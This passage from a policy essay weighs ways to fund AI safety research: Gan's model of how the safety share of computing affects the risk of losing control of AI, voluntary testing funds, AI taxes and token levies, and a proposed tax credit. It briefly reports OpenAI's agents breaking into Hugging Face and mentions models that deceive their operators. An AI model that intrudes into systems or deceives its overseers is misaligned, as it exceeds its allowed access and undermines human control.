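Several researchers and executives have nevertheless proposed a minimum share. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has called for frontier companies to spend at least a fifth of their research budgets on safety. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic would have to more than triple its 6 percent share to reach a fifth and increase it more than fivefold to reach a third. Applied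 to the $40 billion of research computing in the table, the two proposals come to about $8 billion and $13 billion a year. Both are based on judgments about priorities, not on estimates of what the extra research would achieve.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to connect the share spent on safety to the risk. His model follows one company from when AI can automate coding until AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50 percent of computing going to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. In the model, a regulator can move computing into safety but must limit both the loss of service to customers and the delay to each advance in capability.

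The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the monthly risk of that happening if it has not happened yet, is

hazard = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from using models at their current level of capability, k is the risk from each further gain in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard from then on. If H is the hazard summed over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

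Safety knowledge grows faster when safety research gets more computing power, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that when safety research gets 5 percent of a company's computing power, half of the learning comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated computing. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share. Nearly tripling that share, from 5 to 14.8 percent, therefore speeds up learning by only about 36 percent.

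In the main case, customers can lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the 18 months. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent uses up this allowance and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Shifting more of the safety computing to the early months lowers it further. The best schedule that leaves capabilities research unchanged starts with more than a third of all computing in safety, returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, and lowers the probability to 51 percent. Safety knowledge gained early protects against all later risks, and customers lose less when computing is moved to safety early because the models are still weaker. A fixed minimum safety share of a fifth or a third would not capture this advantage.

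The fall from 75 to 51 percent means roughly halving the total hazard. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same schedule lowers it to 14 percent.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured. Gan took the 75 percent probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to 40 percent, and he acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. The main case also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. In one test where the danger continues, a constant safety share like the one described above leaves the probability at 99 percent. Gan presents the results as consequences of the judgments about risk in one scenario, not as forecasts.

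The model also covers whether the computing should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of progress unchanged. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that the company will free when its capabilities research ends. In the main case, with a small allowance and customers able to use all the freed computing, it is better to take the computing from customers. Taking it from capabilities research becomes better if that research already uses more than about 64 percent of computing, because each cut then delays progress less. Gan concludes that Anthropic's 2026 accounts point to cutting capabilities research, though the 73 percent figure behind that conclusion includes free users.

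In Gan's model, only the company's own researchers use the computing, so a regulator who enforced the best schedule could greatly increase safety research without paying for any independent work.

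## From a funding gap to a levy: the argument, the proposals and the objections

The case for a levy therefore depends on who funds safety research as well as how much they spend. Supporters make three complaints about the field's dependence on its current funders, and a levy would address some of them better than others.

### Three complaints about dependence

One complaint is that companies may steer or soften the work they pay for. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They worry that the small organizations that test AI models could end up in the same position. An assessor may depend on one company's contracts, own its shares or hope to work there later. A company can also write the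 terms of its grants to suit its business. Mercor, which supplies human experts for training AI models, announced a $5 million safety research fund in September 2026. According to Manifund, the fund accepts small startups only if they do not sell AI training data, which rules out potential competitors.

A levy would change who pays outside investigators, but they would still need a separate legal right to see AI companies' models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood Research's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving finances Redwood, but OpenAI chose whom to invite.

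A different complaint is that a few donors set the agenda. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research instead of applications. It now typically requires active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated the grant. That lets it move quickly, and it approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. But a researcher whose approach seems unpromising to its staff has few other places to seek funding. A levy would help only if several bodies distributed the money, because one public agency with a billion dollars a year would have as much influence over the field as Coefficient Giving has now.

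Voluntary funding can also stop, as it did when FTX collapsed, and sometimes it never arrives. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund thinks the money never arrived, and the figure is no longer on the foundation's website. A legislature can also repeal a levy, but usually has to do so in public and with some notice.

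Some funders already limit their ties to AI companies. Coefficient Giving donates its equity in them, and Astralis refuses their money, as well as money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. Coefficient Giving's equity could be substantial, because it expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in AI and biosecurity companies by the end of 2027, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). These rules reduce conflicts of interest, but Coefficient Giving's rule doesn't reduce its dominance as a funder, and neither funder can promise that its donors will keep giving.

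### A voluntary fund for testing AI models

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for independent testing. Their model is TÜV, the German system of safety inspection, which began after a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 businesspeople to found an inspection association. Each AI company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. The leading companies' capital expenditure ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion in July 2025, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million, close to what a large American company pays its auditors.

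An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors, so no company would hire its own. Assessors would have to rotate between companies after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. Contributions would grow with the industry. The same rate would raise $500 million from the roughly $1 trillion of AI capital expenditure that Epoch AI expects worldwide in 2026, although much of that spending has nothing to do with frontier models. The formula would also collect little from a developer that rents its chips, because it has little capital expenditure of its own.

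The plan supports only part of the case for a levy. It is voluntary, so a company could refuse to join or stop paying. It also funds only assessments of particular models, not safety research more broadly. An assessor might find that a model deceives its operators, but there might be no money to work out how to prevent it. The plan's useful feature for a levy is that the companies that pay are separate from the body that chooses who receives the money.

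Koivula and Tlaie hoped that the Frontier Model Forum would start their fund, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. That fund started with just over $10 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing every five hours in the first half of 2026. Only part of that money came from industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as contributors, along with Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations.

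The fund has also lost its original outside manager, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The industry association has managed the fund directly since then. Koivula and Tlaie's article, published the month after the announcement, cited Meridian's role as a precedent for independent administration. The fund appears to be winding down, and the association plans to spend what remains on narrow, urgent projects.

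Companies may still give generously for other purposes. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a new fund. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. But Anthropic will own the fund outright, and the company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that its safety research stays in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. The main example it gives of what the fund might address is the effect of AI on workers. The plan does not rule out grants for independent safety research, but it does not commit Anthropic to making them.

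### Taxes on AI and where the money would go

People who want to tax AI rarely want the money mainly for safety research. Kritik Bakış's *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025), a reprint of a Project Syndicate essay by Kevin O'Neil of the Rockefeller Foundation, suggests taxing energy, chips or computing time. It cites existing earmarked taxes such as the American gasoline tax, which pays for highways, and the British television fee, which supports the BBC. It lists safety research as one of six possible uses for an earmarked AI tax, along with electricity grids, education technology, worker training, open-source models and mental-health protections. O'Neil's main concern is that governments tax workers more heavily than the machines that could replace them.

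Two proposals that circulated online in 2023 were more directly about catastrophic risk. One would tax AI profits heavily to discourage investment, and spend some of the revenue on nonprofit safety research. Its author calculated that 400 researchers at $400,000 each would cost only $160 million a year. The other would tax the training of large models, roughly as follows:

tax = rate × parameters × bytes of training data − exemption

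The tax would depend on a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the amount of data it was trained on, and could not fall below zero. Because both quantities are far larger for frontier models, small models would owe very little. With no exemption, a rate that charged $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text would charge 73 cents for a small model that detects skin cancer. The revenue could go to a basic income, job retraining or safety research.

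Both proposals try to slow AI development and raise money, but these aims conflict. The $1 billion tax was about 200 times the estimated cost of the training run, so a company might not train the model, and the tax would then raise nothing. A levy to fund research needs a rate low enough that companies carry on as before and pay it. One commenter objected that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds much more risk than those that follow, so a tax on size would not match the harm. That mismatch is a serious problem for a tax meant as a deterrent, but much less so for a levy meant to raise money.

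American politicians and policy researchers have mostly proposed taxing AI for purposes other than safety research. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, describes taxes on targets ranging from data centers' electricity to robotaxis. The aims given in its summary are to raise public revenue, make data centers pay for the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power. The paper also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, so an ordinary tax on profits would not work as a safety levy. A levy would have to fall on something else, such as revenue, computing or tokens, the small units of text that models process.

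A House bill introduced in the summer of 2026 by Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee takes this approach. Major AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever was higher, and the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. The money would create jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren also want to spend AI taxes on workers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies.

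Safety research would have to compete with these uses, and displaced workers are a larger and more sympathetic constituency than safety researchers. In a poll cited by Ramzanali, 64 percent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, but that doesn't mean they would want the money spent on research.

### What a small levy would raise

Even a low levy would raise a lot of money by the field's standards. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. A 1 percent levy on that would raise $1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A 0.1 percent levy would raise $100 million, somewhat more than Britain planned to spend on its AI Security Institute in 2025/26. The 3 percent levy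 in the House bill would raise about $3 billion from these two companies alone.

Annualized revenue is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so these estimates of what a levy would raise assume that business stays at that level. A levy would raise less in a slump, but company revenue usually falls more slowly than the share prices that donations from AI fortunes depend on.

Britain's gambling levy is a precedent for replacing voluntary contributions with compulsory ones. Gambling companies used to decide how much to give to research, education and treatment. Since April 2025 the law has required them to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of their gross gambling yield, which is what customers stake minus what they win back. Online casinos and bookmakers pay the highest rate. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year and assigned half to treatment, 30 percent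 to prevention and 20 percent to research. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, manages the research share, so gambling companies don't choose the projects.

Britain's gambling levy is close to what supporters of an AI levy want, though the research share is only about £20 million a year. The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to impose the levy, but they did not use it for two decades.

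### Objections and replies

The field may lack people more than money. Coefficient Giving is short of staff time itself and sees more promising projects than people to carry them out. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, a $1 billion levy would pay for 1,000 of them, nearly three times the 373 full-time safety staff that Olson counted at four AI companies. Spending that much quickly would probably drive up salaries or fund weak projects.

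But some good projects go without money. In the summer of 2026 a small program called grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, although its reviewers had endorsed 91. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding the at least 58 endorsed projects that got nothing would have cost roughly $2 million. That is evidence of a real shortage for newcomers, but one far too small to justify $1 billion. Large laboratories could use more money by buying computing, which needs fewer new people. Coefficient Giving also argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than the same money in two years. Together these points favor a levy that starts small and rises on a published schedule.

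Philanthropy is also growing fast. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that nonprofits are preparing to expand. If even a small part of the new AI fortunes went to safety, donors could give more than a 1 percent levy would raise. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it trained. The growth in philanthropy weakens the claim that voluntary money will stay too small, but it barely addresses the complaint about dependence, because much of the new money would come from people who own shares in the companies being studied.

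Earmarked money can also displace existing budgets. If Britain introduced a levy and used the first £66 million to replace what taxpayers now give the AI Security Institute, research would gain nothing from that £66 million. A law could require the government to maintain its current spending, but nobody could prove how much that spending would have grown without the levy. Donors might move to other causes once a levy was in place. The field would then grow less than expected, but it would also depend less on those donors.

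A government that depends on an industry for money may become reluctant to restrain it. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, make this argument against public ownership of AI companies. They think Norway's large holdings in oil companies have slowed its government's action on climate change, and they prefer taxes on energy or tokens. A levy creates a weaker form of this incentive because an agency that received 1 percent of AI companies' revenue would have more to spend when that revenue grew. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive by setting a fixed total each year and dividing it among the companies by revenue. They could also keep the body that awards the grants separate from the one that regulates the companies.

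Companies would probably pass some of the cost to customers, but a 1 percent levy would add at most about 20 cents to a $20 subscription. Competition is a greater concern, because a levy only on domestic companies would favor foreign ones. Charging every company on its sales within the country would avoid most of that problem, though it would still miss free models that people download and run themselves.

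Relabeling is a much bigger problem for rules about how companies spend their own money than for a levy. A company that had to devote a fifth of its research budget to safety could reclassify product work as safety research, and outsiders would struggle to object because teams already differ on where one ends and the other begins. A levy gives companies no reason to do this unless the law lets them deduct their own safety spending. It does give them a reason to understate their AI revenue, for instance by selling through an affiliate. The House bill addresses this by taxing certain transactions between affiliated companies. Grant recipients could also relabel their work, so the body awarding the money would still need a clear definition of safety research.

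### A tax credit instead

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants to reward companies for doing more safety research themselves. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* proposes a 25 percent tax credit for developers of frontier models. It argues that companies have the money, the expertise and the best access to the newest models, but do too little research that mostly benefits the public. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities.

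In Haykel's example, a company with $1 billion in pre-tax income spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives a $10 million benefit. The benefit's actual value is unclear because Haykel calls it a credit but describes it as income exempt from tax. A credit would reduce the company's tax bill by $10 million, while an exemption at the 21 percent federal rate would save it only $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what it spent.

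The requirement to increase spending is also weaker than it looks, because even a small increase would qualify all of a company's spending. If the company had spent $39 million the year before, a true credit on the full $40 million would cost the government $10 million for $1 million of additional research. A credit on the increase alone would cost $250,000. Companies without taxable profits would get nothing from an ordinary credit, so Haykel suggests that the government could pay it in cash or let them transfer it to others.

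A credit would be simpler to set up than a levy, because it needs no new body to choose projects, and it would support research at the companies that have the most capable models. But it would be especially open to relabeling, because its eight qualifying areas include fairness, data privacy and "human-AI collaboration," which could cover much ordinary product design. The publication requirement would help outsiders judge the subsidized research, although companies could redact findings for security reasons. The companies would still control the research and could end it whenever the tax saving no longer seemed worth it.
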